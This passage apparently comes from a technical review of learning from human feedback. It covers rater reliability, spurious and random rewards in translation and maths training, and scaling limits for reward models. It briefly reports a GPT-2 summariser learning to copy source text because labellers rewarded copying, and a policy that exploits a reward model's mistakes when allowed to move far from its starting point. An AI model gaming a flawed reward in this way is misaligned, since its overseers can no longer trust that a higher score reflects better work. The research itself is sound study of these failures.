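*Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) gives a clear example from SummEval, a public collection of ratings from 2021. Three experts and five crowdworkers rated the same 1,600 summaries of news articles from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Both groups were reliable. For coherence, the experts' average rating had a reliability of 0.79 and the crowdworkers' average had a reliability of 0.83, but the correlation between the two averages was only 0.04. The correlation was no higher than 0.07 on any of the four qualities.

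One crowdworker's ratings predicted the rest of the group's fairly well, with correlations of about 0.6, so the crowdworkers were clearly not rating at random. The article being summarised accounted for 11 to 16 per cent of the variation in their ratings. Differences between the 16 systems that wrote the summaries accounted for only about 1 per cent, no more than chance would produce, compared with 18 to 34 per cent in the experts' ratings. A developer who trained a summariser on the crowdworkers' ratings would have had reliable data with almost no information about which systems wrote better summaries.

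SummEval doesn't prove that the experts were right. They rated in two rounds and saw one another's scores before the second, which must have increased their agreement. In the first round their agreement (alpha) was 0.41, lower than the crowdworkers' 0.49, so a developer choosing between the groups by alpha alone would have picked the crowdworkers. Narayanan could not identify the cause of the difference and points out that the two groups followed different procedures.

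A similar divergence had already appeared in machine translation. Freitag and colleagues (2021), cited by Narayanan, asked professional translators to mark errors in translations that crowdworkers had already scored, and the two sets of judgements produced substantially different rankings of the translation systems. Checking for such a divergence requires separate ratings from two identifiable groups who judged the same items. Narayanan audited 13 datasets used to validate automatic judges and concluded that few release such ratings.

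### Simulated raters

In theory, then, random errors increase the amount of feedback needed, and some biases can ruin the result. Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback*, tested how such errors affect a translation system a year before the Heidelberg experiment. They treated a sentence-level BLEU score as the true quality of each translation and distorted it to imitate human raters. The system translated TED talks from German and Chinese, learning from one distorted score immediately after each translation. It made a single pass through about 167,000 German sentences and 165,000 Chinese ones. With undistorted scores, the same training raised the average sentence score by 2.8 points for German and 1.1 for Chinese.

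One distortion made the scores coarser. Rounding them to six levels did not reduce the gain, and even limiting them to 0 or 1 left a gain of at least a point. A five-star scale is therefore unlikely to be too coarse for learning.

The second distortion was random error. Nguyen and colleagues estimated its size from real crowdworkers' ratings of 7,200 sentences, in which people could easily give anything from 20 to 80 to a translation that averaged 50 out of 100. The system tolerated a fifth of this variance with no loss. At the full human level, the gains shrank by about 30 per cent in both languages. Nguyen and colleagues found random error to be the most harmful of the three distortions, but most of the improvement survived it. (In their 2020 review, Kreutzer and colleagues cited this simulation to show "how badly" translation systems handle human-level noise, which seems too pessimistic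 a reading.)

Finally, they simulated consistently harsh or generous raters by raising each score, which ran from 0 to 1, to a power. The system kept at least 90 per cent of its gain for most settings. Only extreme harshness did serious damage, reducing the gain by 35 per cent in the worst case. With a power of 4, a score of 0.3 falls to 0.008, which makes a mediocre translation almost indistinguishable from a terrible one.

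Harshness of this kind is a shared bias, but its small effect is consistent with the previous argument because a harsh rater still puts better translations above worse ones. Nguyen and colleagues did not simulate raters who put them in the wrong order, for instance by preferring fluent mistranslations. The random errors they simulated were also independent and centred on the right answer. The simulation thus supports the claim that more feedback can make up for random error, but it doesn't show that real feedback contains only random error.

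### What went wrong at eBay

The eBay study had 148,000 real star ratings, about as many as Nguyen and colleagues simulated in each experiment. Shoppers on eBay's Spanish site could hover over a product's translated title, see the English original and give the translation one to five stars. They had no instructions on what the stars meant. About 58 per cent of the 69,412 titles averaged a full five stars. Two thirds of all the titles had only one rating, and the rest had about four each.

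Kreutzer and colleagues gave three bilingual experts detailed written instructions and had them rate 1,000 of the titles again. The experts' agreement was low, at 0.12 on Fleiss' kappa, another measure that corrects for chance. This figure isn't comparable with the TED study's alphas, because kappa treats the stars as unordered categories and counts a 4 against a 5 as a complete disagreement. The experts' average ratings had almost no correlation with the shoppers' (−0.05).

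Moderate random error can't explain a correlation that low. If two averages measure the same thing, the correlation between them should be about √(R₁ · R₂), where R₁ and R₂ are their reliabilities. Even if both reliabilities were only 0.3, the expected correlation would be 0.3, and with 1,000 titles chance would shift it by about 0.03 in either direction. The shoppers' stars must have been either almost pure noise or a measure of something other than what the experts had in mind.

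Some evidence supports the second explanation. When Kreutzer and colleagues showed 2,000 of the shoppers' ratings to three other bilingual annotators, the majority endorsed only 42 per cent of them. The annotators tended to accept the high ratings and reject the low ones. For example, the translated title of a packet of bean seeds got one star from shoppers but 4.7 from experts. Kreutzer and colleagues suggest that shoppers may have been rating the product, its picture or their experience with eBay, and could not rule out deliberate sabotage.

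The training results were as poor as these figures suggest. The translation system started at 28.4 BLEU and scored 28.2 after learning directly from the stars. Kreutzer and colleagues then repeated the training with the stars shuffled randomly among the translations, which removed any connection between a rating and its title. The score was again 28.2, so the real ratings were no more useful to this method than shuffled ones.

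A variant with a reward model did no better, at 28.4. On ratings held out from training, the model's predictions correlated at only 0.12 with the shoppers' stars, whereas a model of the same design trained on simulated BLEU scores reached 0.88. The learning methods had also worked in simulations on the same kind of text, so Kreutzer and colleagues blamed the ratings. That inference is reasonable, but the simulated scores were both consistent and closely related to the final BLEU test, so the simulations can't show whether the stars failed because they were unreliable or because they were invalid. The distinction is crucial for a company deciding whether to collect ten times as many stars, and the stars' near-zero correlation with expert opinion is a reason for pessimism.

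### A better signal from the same shoppers

eBay also had a record of what people did when they searched. A shopper typed a query in Spanish, eBay translated it into English and found matching products, and the shopper clicked on one of the translated titles. Kreutzer and colleagues kept about 164,000 of these cases. They rewarded the system for each word in its translation of a clicked title that also appeared in the shopper's query. For instance, one person searched for a bicycle lock with the word *candado*, while eBay's title called it a *cerradura*. Both words can mean "lock", but the reward favours the one that the shopper used.

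This signal comes from shoppers' own words, without anyone having to give an opinion. Shoppers had a reason to choose those words well because they wanted to find something. Learning from the signal raised query recall, which measures overlap with the shoppers' words, from the original system's 46.0 to 68.1. A system trained on the same logged translations without the signal scored 63.2.

The gain in general translation quality was much smaller. The system trained with the search signal reached 34.5 BLEU, six points above the original, but training on the logged translations alone reached 34.4. The signal mainly taught the system to use shoppers' vocabulary, which is what the reward measured. It had to be combined with ordinary training, because a system trained on the signal alone would have produced titles containing only query words. A signal can be useful for one purpose and still be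 an incomplete measure of quality. Clicks, ratings and corrections from users of today's chat products raise the same issue.

### Why eBay and TED are not a controlled comparison

The two studies differ in too many ways to show that learning failed in one and succeeded in the other because of how reliable the feedback was. The TED study had far more ratings per item and used full sentences selected for clear differences, whereas the shoppers rated keyword titles as they came up. The titles may simply be hard to rate, since even the eBay experts, who had instructions and no products to distract them, barely agreed.

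The training also differed. The TED reward model's training data included automatic scores, which could have helped the model even if the human ratings had been poor. Training directly on ratings gained nothing at eBay and only half a BLEU point on TED talks.

A controlled test would change one thing at a time. Researchers could ask the same students to rate eBay titles, or add increasing amounts of random error to the TED ratings and train a new system at each level. They could also shuffle the TED ratings, as was done with the eBay ratings. Without such a test, the evidence that reliability made the difference comes mostly from theory and from Nguyen and colleagues' simulation.

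### Ratings or comparisons

Psychologists have long assumed that people find it easier to compare two things than to score one. The Heidelberg students found comparing only slightly easier. On a scale from 1 (very difficult) to 10 (very easy), they gave the comparison task an average of 5.7 and the rating task 4.8.

Kreutzer and colleagues nevertheless wrote in their 2020 review that ratings had proved more reliable, with an alpha of 0.51 against 0.39. Those figures were calculated after dropping inconsistent raters, which left eight people in one task and five in the other. With all raters included, the alphas were 0.28 and 0.24, and the difference was not significant. It is safer to conclude that the two forms of feedback were about equally reliable.

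The system trained on ratings did better than the one trained on comparisons, scoring 28.1 BLEU to 27.8. The simulation showed a similar gap, but this is weak evidence that ratings are inherently more informative, because the simulated comparisons were noisy even when one translation was clearly better. Kreutzer and colleagues calculated the probability of preferring one translation to another by putting the translations' BLEU scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, into the Bradley-Terry formula. Under that formula, even a perfect translation beats a worthless one only 73 per cent of the time, and a score of 0.5 beats 0.3 only 55 per cent of the time.

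Comparisons have since become the usual feedback for training language models. The 2026 Google DeepMind system described earlier learned from them. Its success shows that comparisons can work well, but not that they work better than ratings.

The choice between ratings and comparisons probably depends on how many judgements each person gives. Standardising made the 2018 ratings more consistent, and it was possible because every student gave 1,000 of them. If a shopper rates only one title, there is too little data to estimate their rating habits. Comparisons avoid this problem because a harsh rater and a generous one can still agree on which of two answers is better. But each comparison requires reading two answers, so a fair test would give people who rate and people who compare equal time rather than equal numbers of judgements, then compare the resulting systems.

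## Whether the reward caused the improvement

The Heidelberg system scored 1.1 BLEU higher on TED talks after training with human feedback. But the training also introduced several other changes, any of which could have raised the score.

The policy was trained on German sentences from TED talks, so it may have adapted to that kind of text regardless of the rewards. Training on its own output may also have raised the probability of words that were already likely. The reward model was trained on 90,000 automatically scored translations as well as the 800 that people rated, so the improvement may have come mostly from the automatic scores. Researchers also usually save many versions of a system during training and keep the one that does best on a development set, so even training with uninformative rewards can produce a version that scores better by chance.

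Researchers can separate these causes by repeating the training with one ingredient removed.

| Control run | What it removes | What could still raise the score |
|---|---|---|
| Constant or random reward | All information about which outputs are better | New inputs, greater confidence, lucky versions |
| Reward model trained on shuffled human ratings | The link between each rating and its translation | All of the above, plus the automatic scores |
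| Reward model trained on the automatic scores alone | The human ratings | The same as with shuffled ratings |

In the eBay study, a run with shuffled ratings scored the same as the run with real ratings. Most studies of the period did not include this control.

### A constant reward that worked as well as a real one

Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019), in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, trained a German-English system on reference translations and then trained it further with REINFORCE, using a reward based on BLEU. Its score on a test set of news articles rose from 30.31 to 30.73. As a control, they repeated the second stage with a constant reward of 1, and the score rose to 30.72.

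"On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation" attributes gains like this to a "peakiness effect", in which training concentrates probability on the words that were already most likely. Suppose that, at some point in a sentence, the policy gives "lock" a probability of 80 per cent and "clasp" 20 per cent, and every choice earns a reward of 1. REINFORCE makes whichever word it samples more likely. The lead of "lock" grows a little each time "lock" is sampled, which happens four times out of five, and shrinks by four times as much each time "clasp" is sampled. These changes cancel out on average, but only over many samples.

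A real system chooses among about 30,000 words and word fragments, and it rarely samples from the same position in the same sentence more than a few times. Most of the unlikely words therefore never come up, and the large corrections that would balance the small gains seldom happen. Choshen and colleagues measured the effect using entropy, which is lower when probability is concentrated on fewer words. Training with the BLEU reward reduced the average entropy of the system's word choices from 3.45 to 2.82.

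It is less clear why a sharper distribution should give better translations. Making the most likely word even more likely doesn't by itself change which word ranks first. Choshen and colleagues cite earlier work on text generation in which lowering the sampling temperature brought gains similar to those of a more elaborate training method. They also found that both rewards moved some correct words from second place to first.

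They doubted that REINFORCE could do much more than this. In a simulation, they gave the correct word the highest reward and tracked its probability. The word became the policy's first choice within 100,000 updates if it started second, but not if it started third or fourth. In the real system, when the first choice was wrong, the correct word ranked fourth or lower about half the time.

They concluded from these results and the two nearly identical scores that the BLEU gains in their experiments probably came from side effects such as peakiness, not from the reward. However, any reward would have had difficulty improving the system in this test, because the sentences came from a collection it had already trained on with reference translations, which left little for it to learn from a BLEU reward.

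### What happened in a new domain

In *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021) repeated the test with and without a change of domain. They trained one system on general text and another on TED talks, then trained both further with reinforcement learning on TED talks. The rewards were again BLEU scores, and the table shows BLEU on a TED test set.

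| Further training | System new to TED talks | System already trained on TED talks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.35 | 34.12 |
| Constant reward | 20.35 | 34.13 |
| BLEU reward, one sample per sentence | 22.62 | 34.24 |
| The same, minus the average reward | 24.53 | 34.40 |
| Best single-sample setting | 24.86 | 34.51 |
| BLEU reward, five samples per sentence | 27.08 | 34.68 |
| Supervised training on references | 29.38 | not applicable |

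In the new domain, informative rewards raised the score by as much as 6.7 points. A constant reward left the score unchanged in all three runs, presumably because training only made the system worse and the selection procedure kept the original version. With a learning rate ten times smaller, the constant reward raised the score by 0.09 points.

The constant reward more than doubled the average probability of the policy's most probable word, a larger increase than any BLEU reward produced, yet translation did not improve. Increased peakiness alone was therefore not enough. Kiegeland and Kreutzer also tested the effect of new inputs by training the system on its own translations of the TED sentences, without rewards, and the score stayed at 20.35.

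In the familiar domain, even the best method gained only about half a point. Kiegeland and Kreutzer suggest that this explains the earlier result, since a useless reward can easily match a useful one when there is almost nothing to gain. That is plausible, but it doesn't explain why a constant reward gained 0.41 in the 2019 study and only 0.01 in the familiar domain in theirs. Subtracting the average reward also helped in their study, but it had stopped the 2019 system from learning at all.

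The 2019 study still shows that, without a control, a gain of a few tenths of a point is poor evidence that a system learned anything from the reward. The 2021 study shows that a translation system can learn a lot about unfamiliar text from accurate rewards. Neither study used human ratings, so they don't show how much a system can learn from an inaccurate reward model.

### Random rewards in reasoning models

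The same question came up again in 2025, this time about much larger effects. Developers had begun to train language models on mathematics with "verifiable" rewards, where a program checks the final answer and gives 1 if it is right and 0 if not. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) replaced this check with a coin toss. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematical model that Alibaba had released in 2024, and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

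The model initially solved 49.4 per cent of the problems. Rewarding correct answers raised this by 29.1 percentage points, rewarding only answers that matched a wrong solution raised it by 24.1, and rewarding answers at random raised it by 21.4. With the random and wrong-answer rewards, Meta's Llama models and the Allen Institute's OLMo models mostly improved little or got worse.

The random rewards cannot have taught the model any mathematics, but Shao and colleagues found that they changed how it used what it already knew. Before training, Qwen wrote Python code in 65 per cent of its answers, although it could not run the code, and those answers were more often correct than the rest. Training with random rewards raised the share to over 90 per cent. Making the model begin its answer with a sentence about using Python raised its accuracy from 49.4 to 64.4 per cent without any training. In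 a follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, the team reported a gain of 19.4 points from adding irrelevant text to the prompt.

Random rewards may favour some habits over others because of the training algorithm, GRPO. It compares several answers to the same question and subtracts their average reward, so random rewards should strengthen each habit as often as they weaken it. But GRPO also limits how far a word's probability can move, typically to 20 per cent either way. Below the lower limit, only rewards still have an effect, and above the upper limit, only penalties do.

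*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a word with a probability of 85 per cent. Its upper limit is 102 per cent, which it can never reach, while its lower limit is 68 per cent. Random rewards can therefore raise the word's probability again after a fall, but have no matching downward effect after a rise. This "clipping bias" favours whatever the model already does most. When Shao and colleagues removed the limits, random rewards no longer gave a reliable gain, although some runs still improved by chance.

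### Rival explanations

Wu and colleagues argued that Qwen had seen the test problems during training. Given the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6 per cent of cases, compared with 3.8 per cent for a Llama model. On a newer set of problems, Qwen's rate was zero. Wu and colleagues then generated arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen's performance on these, while random rewards gave no reliable gain. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) develops this explanation, proposing that uninformative rewards make the model retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning.

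The starting score was also misleadingly low. Qwen did worse on questions in the standard chat format, and Wu and colleagues found that much of the apparent gain came from adapting to that format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu similarly argue that reinforcement learning should at least beat what a better prompt achieves without training. A gain from human feedback likewise means little if the original system was badly set up.

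Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, disputed the clipping explanation. They calculated that the bias from clipping was too small to matter and reported gains from random rewards in models outside the Qwen family. They argued that stronger models benefit because fewer of their randomly rewarded answers are wrong.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence. It tested versions of a single OLMo model saved at different points in its original training, using newly generated arithmetic problems so that the model could not have memorised the answers. The version saved at the end of general training solved 2.5 per cent of the problems. Correct rewards added 79.5 points on average, and random rewards only 4.3. For a version saved slightly later, after training on more specialised material had begun, random rewards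 added 26.8 points to a starting score of 13.5.

The eight runs behind that average varied widely. Four of them reached between 59 and 77.5 per cent and produced most of the gain. Across twelve versions from this later stage, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to the gain of 26.8, so a single successful run would have been very misleading.

Mao and colleagues also trained two versions of the model on exactly the same answers, with the same random rewards. The later version gained more (13.7 points compared with 2.9 in one comparison), and the quality of the answers can't explain this difference. In another test, they replaced the questions with random text but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem. Accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5 to as much as 68.5 per cent in the best run. Without the instruction, it never exceeded 23 per cent. Apparently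 the instruction brought out a way of answering that the model already had, and training sometimes made the model use it consistently.

The effect of random rewards also depends on the range of training questions. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) found in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* that random rewards can help when all the questions are mathematical and the model already tends to answer them correctly. With a broad mixture of questions, random rewards made the model's output less certain and its performance worse.

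*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, considers the cause still open because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings. The explanations may each be right about some models. Memorisation fits Qwen's results on MATH-500 well, but it can't explain OLMo's gains on new problems. Under any of these explanations, a large gain can come from abilities the model already had, so a study of human feedback needs an uninformative reward for comparison, several runs with each reward and preferably more than one model. Shao and colleagues recommend random rewards as a standard baseline for this reason.

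### What remains open about the 2018 result

Kreutzer and colleagues reported no run with constant, random or shuffled rewards, and none with a reward model trained only on the automatic scores. They would have learned little from a constant reward and would have needed random or shuffled ones, because their algorithm subtracted the running average of past rewards from each new reward. If every translation scores 1, that average soon reaches 1, the difference becomes zero and the policy stops changing.

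Their results show that the quality of the reward mattered. Training with accurate automatic scores for every sampled translation gained 5.5 points, while training with the reward model learned from human comparisons gained 0.8. Both runs could have benefited from new inputs and greater confidence, so these effects can't explain the gap between them. But they could explain much of a gain as small as 1.1 points.

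The later domain-adaptation experiment makes this less likely. Kiegeland and Kreutzer also adapted a German-English system from general text to TED talks, and neither a constant reward nor practice on new sentences helped. However, they used a newer type of translation system and did not test the low sampling temperature used in the 2018 study. Still, it is reasonable to believe the reward model's scores caused most of the 2018 gain.

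This does not show that the human ratings caused the improvement. The 2021 rewards were exact BLEU scores, so the closest match in the 2018 study is the run that gained 5.5 points without human feedback. A reward model trained on 90,000 BLEU scores might well have learned to give garbled or incomplete translations low scores without human ratings. The best evidence that the system learned from the ratings is the half point gained by training on them directly, without a reward model or automatic scores. But that run had no shuffled control either.

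The missing experiment would be easy to run, because the ratings and the code are public. It would compare a reward model trained on the automatic scores and the real ratings with one trained on the automatic scores and shuffled ratings, and one trained on the automatic scores alone. In the main 2018 experiments, BLEU varied by less than 0.1 between repeated runs, so a few runs for each reward model should reveal a difference of 0.3.

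The run with automatic scores alone would also give the learning curve its proper starting point, which is the procedure's score with no human ratings. That score may differ from the untouched system's 27.0. If it were 27.2, the 800 rated translations would have added 0.9 points. If it were 28.0, they would have added only 0.1, and the published gain would be very weak evidence of what more human feedback could do.

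## How few judgements are enough and what more of them add

The 2018 study measured a single point on its learning curve. Other researchers have since measured more of similar curves, using from a few hundred to hundreds of thousands of comparisons. In most of these experiments, a modest number of judgements produced a large part of the gain, and each further doubling added a small amount.

### Why a few judgements can go a long way

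A translation system trained on millions of sentence pairs already produces some good translations, along with mediocre and bad ones. Feedback only has to make the good ones more likely, not teach the system German or English.

Suppose one in ten of a system's translations of a sentence is excellent. If the system produces ten and a reliable judge picks the best, the chance of getting an excellent one rises from 10 to 65 per cent without any training. This is called best-of-n sampling. Its KL divergence from the original policy is usually calculated as log n − (n − 1)/n, which is only 1.4 for ten samples. Reinforcement learning is meant to achieve a similar result with a single sample, by making the outputs a judge would have picked more likely.

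Feedback can only select among outputs the policy already produces. In the 2019 translation experiments with BLEU rewards, training rarely made a correct word the system's top choice if that word started far down its ranking.

The reward model also has to learn from the judgements what "better" means, and it needs fewer of them when the standard is simple. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots that started with no skill. People watched pairs of clips lasting one or two seconds and chose the better one. With 700 comparisons, which take less than an hour at three to five seconds each, the robots did nearly as well on eight tasks as robots trained on the true reward. Seven Atari games were harder. Agents trained on 5,500 comparisons learned substantially in most of the games but often did worse than agents trained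 on the true score.

The robots needed so few comparisons because the true rewards were simple functions of position and speed, and they could train in simulation without anyone watching. A language model instead benefits from having done most of its training before the feedback began.

### From style to summaries

OpenAI researchers soon applied the method to text. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes experiments with GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters. In one task, the model continued passages from books, and people picked the most positive and happy of four continuations. After training on 5,000 such choices, people preferred the trained model's continuations to the original model's 88 per cent of the time. Extra data hardly mattered, since the model trained on 5,000 choices won 48 per cent of direct comparisons with one trained on 20,000.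 The results for vividly descriptive writing were almost the same.

For summarisation, by contrast, the team collected 60,000 choices for each of two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and summarising news articles. The paid labellers preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones 96 per cent of the time for Reddit and 84 per cent for news. These figures are suspiciously high for a model of that size, and they arose because the model had mostly learned to copy. It copied whole sentences from the source 71 per cent of the time for Reddit and 98 per cent for news. Labellers preferred a plain copy of the source's first three sentences to the model's summaries.

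The researchers suspected that some labellers were checking for copied text as a quick test of a summary's accuracy. On Reddit summaries, the labellers' choices matched the researchers' own only 46 per cent of the time. The researchers matched one another about 60 per cent of the time, and guessing among the four options would give 25 per cent. More data of this kind would not have solved the problem. On Reddit, the model trained on 60,000 choices won only 40 per cent of comparisons with one trained on 30,000, although the researchers warned that these comparisons were noisy.

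A year later, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, obtained much better summaries from about the same number of judgements. They trained their labellers, answered questions in a shared chat room and kept checking how often labellers agreed with researchers. On pairs of summaries, the two groups agreed 77 per cent of the time. A model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on about 65,000 comparisons, wrote summaries that people preferred to the Reddit users' own 61 per cent of the time. For a model more than five times as large but trained only on examples, the figure was 43 per cent. The labels were better than in 2019, but the models were also larger and the training method had improved.

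Stiennon and colleagues also found that, between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons, each doubling of the data raised the reward model's accuracy on new comparisons by about 1.1 percentage points. Doubling the model's size added 1.8. The eightfold increase in data therefore added about 3.3 points, and another 3.3 at the same rate would take 512,000 comparisons. That rate couldn't continue indefinitely, because a large reward model trained on all the data was already approaching the accuracy of a single human.

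Below some minimum number of comparisons, a reward model may learn almost nothing. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) tested this in a simulation, where a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for people and labelled pairs of answers to a broad range of instructions. Reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters learned from those labels. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, models of every size did little better than chance, and using them to select outputs brought little gain. Above that number, they all improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster.

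Using four times as many comparisons improved the result substantially, but going over the same comparisons four times instead of once did not improve it at all.

The minimum number of judgements depends on the task and on what the reward model has already learned, so the figure of 2,000 is best read as a warning about broad tasks and the models of 2022. The Heidelberg experiment succeeded with only 800 translations, but these had up to 16 ratings each, and its reward model learned from 90,000 automatic scores at the same time. Its task was also much narrower than following instructions of every kind. GPT-2 learned to write happier text from as few as 2,500 choices, and the robots needed only 700.

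### The square root of a logarithm

Until recently nobody had a formula for what additional comparisons are worth. In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one. They proved that, under certain assumptions, the gain Δ from training can't exceed

Δ ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here Δ is the increase in average gold reward over the starting policy, and σ is the standard deviation of the gold reward across possible responses. M is the number of comparisons. K is the divergence budget, the limit on how far the policy may move from its starting point. Finally, p is the share of all responses that are relevant to any one prompt, which expresses how much a judgement made for one prompt helps with another. The logarithm is natural.

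The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. More comparisons are useless if the policy can hardly move, and letting the policy move further doesn't help if there are few comparisons. Moving further can even do harm, because the policy starts to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend letting K grow in line with log(pM).

The proof assumes a large collection of responses whose rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The starting policy's choices don't depend on the rewards, so its average reward is μ.

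The limit from K comes from a general inequality about two probability distributions. For any positive number t, the new policy's average of t(R − μ) is at most K plus the logarithm of the old policy's average of exp(t(R − μ)). For a bell curve that logarithm is at most t²σ²/2. Dividing by t gives

Δ ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

The right-hand side is smallest when t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

M limits the policy's reward because M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and on average at most 2pM of those are relevant to a given prompt. The comparisons give no information about any other response, so its expected reward is just the average. The policy therefore can't do better than the best of about 2pM draws from the bell curve. The expected best of N draws is at most σ√(2 log N) above the mean, and adding 1 inside the logarithm covers prompts for which no compared response is relevant.

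The slow growth is a property of bell curves, where each tenfold increase in the number of candidates adds less than the one before. On average, the best of 10 candidates lies 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 lies 2.5 above, and the best of 1,000 lies 3.2 above.

The table applies the formula to 800 comparisons and to a hundred times as many, assuming that K is large enough not to matter.

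| Share of responses relevant to a prompt, p | Limit with 800 comparisons | Limit with 80,000 comparisons | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.8σ | 4.9σ | 1.3 |
| 0.01 | 2.4σ | 3.8σ | 1.6 |
| 0.0001 | 0.5σ | 2.4σ | 4.4 |

In the top row, a hundred times as much data raises the limit by just over a quarter. Doubling the limit from 3.8σ to 7.7σ would take about 3.3 trillion comparisons. But 800 comparisons already allow a great deal in this row, since a response 3.8 standard deviations above the mean is better than all but about one in 14,000.

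The bottom row is very different. When pM is much smaller than 1, log(1 + 2pM) is close to 2pM and the limit grows with the square root of M, so a hundred times as much data can raise the limit by a factor of up to ten. More judgements are very valuable while they are too sparse to help with most prompts, and the returns become logarithmic only later.

The case for the 2018 forecast depends heavily on which row of the table describes translation. If the gain of 1.1 BLEU had grown in the proportions shown there, 80,000 rated translations would have raised BLEU by 1.4, 1.8 or 4.8 points. The bottom row could be the right one, since the reward model was a small network that ranked new translations poorly, and the simulated system with unlimited accurate scores gained 5.5 points. But nobody has measured p for translation, and the formula concerns comparisons and gold reward, not ratings and BLEU.

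The figures in the table are upper limits. Aouad and colleagues also describe a procedure that comes within a constant factor of the limit. It takes about √(2M) responses and compares each with all the others. With 800 comparisons it covers 40 responses, and if all are relevant and the labels are exact, the best is on average 2.2σ above the mean. With 80,000 it covers 400, and the best is about 3.0σ above. The constant-factor guarantee holds only when p · √(2M) is at least 4, so it doesn't apply to the two lower rows at 800 comparisons.

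A more serious limitation is that the proof assumes rewards are independent, so learning that one response is good gives no information about any other. Real reward models are useful because they generalise. The Heidelberg model scored translations that nobody had rated, which would be impossible if each translation's quality were unrelated to every other's. "Response" could be read as a type of response, so that a judgement applies to everything of that type, but then the proof becomes more of an analogy. The practical case for the formula depends on experiments.

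### Testing the formula

Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the source of the gold reward. They took 1,000 prompts that people had typed into a public chatbot comparison site, generated 600 responses to each, and had the large model label 300 pairs per prompt. They then trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. They enlarged the datasets by adding prompts, so the smallest covered two prompts and the largest covered all 1,000.

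The test used 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each. For each reward model, the researchers selected the highest-scoring response from samples of various sizes and recorded the best average gold reward that any sample size achieved. They compared four shapes for the learning curve. The table gives the results for the smallest reward model with exact labels. R² is the share of the variation that a curve explains.

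| Gain grows in proportion to | R² |
|---|---|
| √(log M) | 0.992 |
| log M | 0.990 |
| √M | 0.803 |
| M | 0.571 |

The experiment clearly rules out growth in proportion to M or its square root over this range, but it separates √(log M) from log M much less well. With exact labels and the two larger reward models, √(log M) fitted significantly better. With the smallest reward model, the difference in fit was not statistically significant, and with noisy labels, log M fitted slightly better. The two shapes have similar consequences for planning data collection, because each doubling of M adds a constant amount under log M and slightly less than the previous doubling under √(log M).

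Noise did not change the general shape either. In the noisy runs, the simulated rater reversed 33.6 per cent of the labels. If those errors were spread evenly over all pairs, the usual discount would make each label carry about a ninth as much information as a clean one. Dividing 80,000 by nine lowers the top row's limit only from 4.9σ to 4.4σ, because returns are logarithmic.

Even the reward models trained on 600 comparisons fitted the curve, with no sign that a minimum of around 2,000 was needed. This suggests that newer pretrained models already encode more of what makes an answer good before reward training, though the two simulations differ in too many ways to be sure.

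The experiment only selected among responses from a fixed policy. It used no human judgements and trained no policy. Its largest samples correspond to a divergence of about 8. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning produces far more divergence than selection for a similar improvement, so the formula still needs to be tested with a trained policy.

### Choosing which outputs people judge

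If more comparisons of the same kind add little, an alternative is to collect more informative ones. Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind did this with a reward model that estimates its own uncertainty. The model has 100 small networks on top of a shared language model with 9 billion parameters. Each network starts from different random values, but all of them learn from the same comparisons, so their predictions converge where the data is clear and still differ where it isn't.

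For each prompt, the policy generates 16 responses, which form 120 pairs. Each small network predicts the probability that a person would prefer one response in a pair to the other. The system then selects for judgement the pair whose predictions have the highest variance.

The networks' average prediction can be close to 50 per cent without the variance being high. If all 100 networks predict 50 per cent, the variance is zero, and the system treats the pair as a tie that it can learn little from. If half predict 90 per cent and the other half 10 per cent, the average is still 50 but the variance is 0.16, and a judgement will show which half is right. In one example, the task was to classify a remark about the water in vegetables as positive or negative. The least informative pair of responses was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral."

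The system also learns continuously. It updates the reward model and the policy after every 64 choices, so each new judgement is about the current policy's outputs. The baseline, which Asghari and colleagues call offline RLHF, collects all its judgements on the original policy's outputs before training begins. Earlier attempts at continuous training had collapsed after a while, but adding a small positive constant to every reward signal prevented this.

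The new system needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match the baseline's performance with 200,000. Asghari and colleagues extended both learning curves and predicted that the new system with a million choices would match the baseline with a billion, a thousandfold gain in data efficiency.

The tenfold figure comes from a measurement, but it needs careful reading because the baseline's curve is so flat. Asghari and colleagues fitted the formula

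w(n) = 1 − 0.5 · (n/a)^(−b)

where w is the share of contests that the trained policy wins against the original one, n is the number of choices, and a and b are constants. The share it loses is 1 − w, and dividing that share by a factor f takes f^(1/b) times as much data. Suppose, for illustration, that b is 0.05. Lowering the losses from 30 to 27 per cent then takes 8 times as much data. If b is 0.02, the same three points take 194 times as much.

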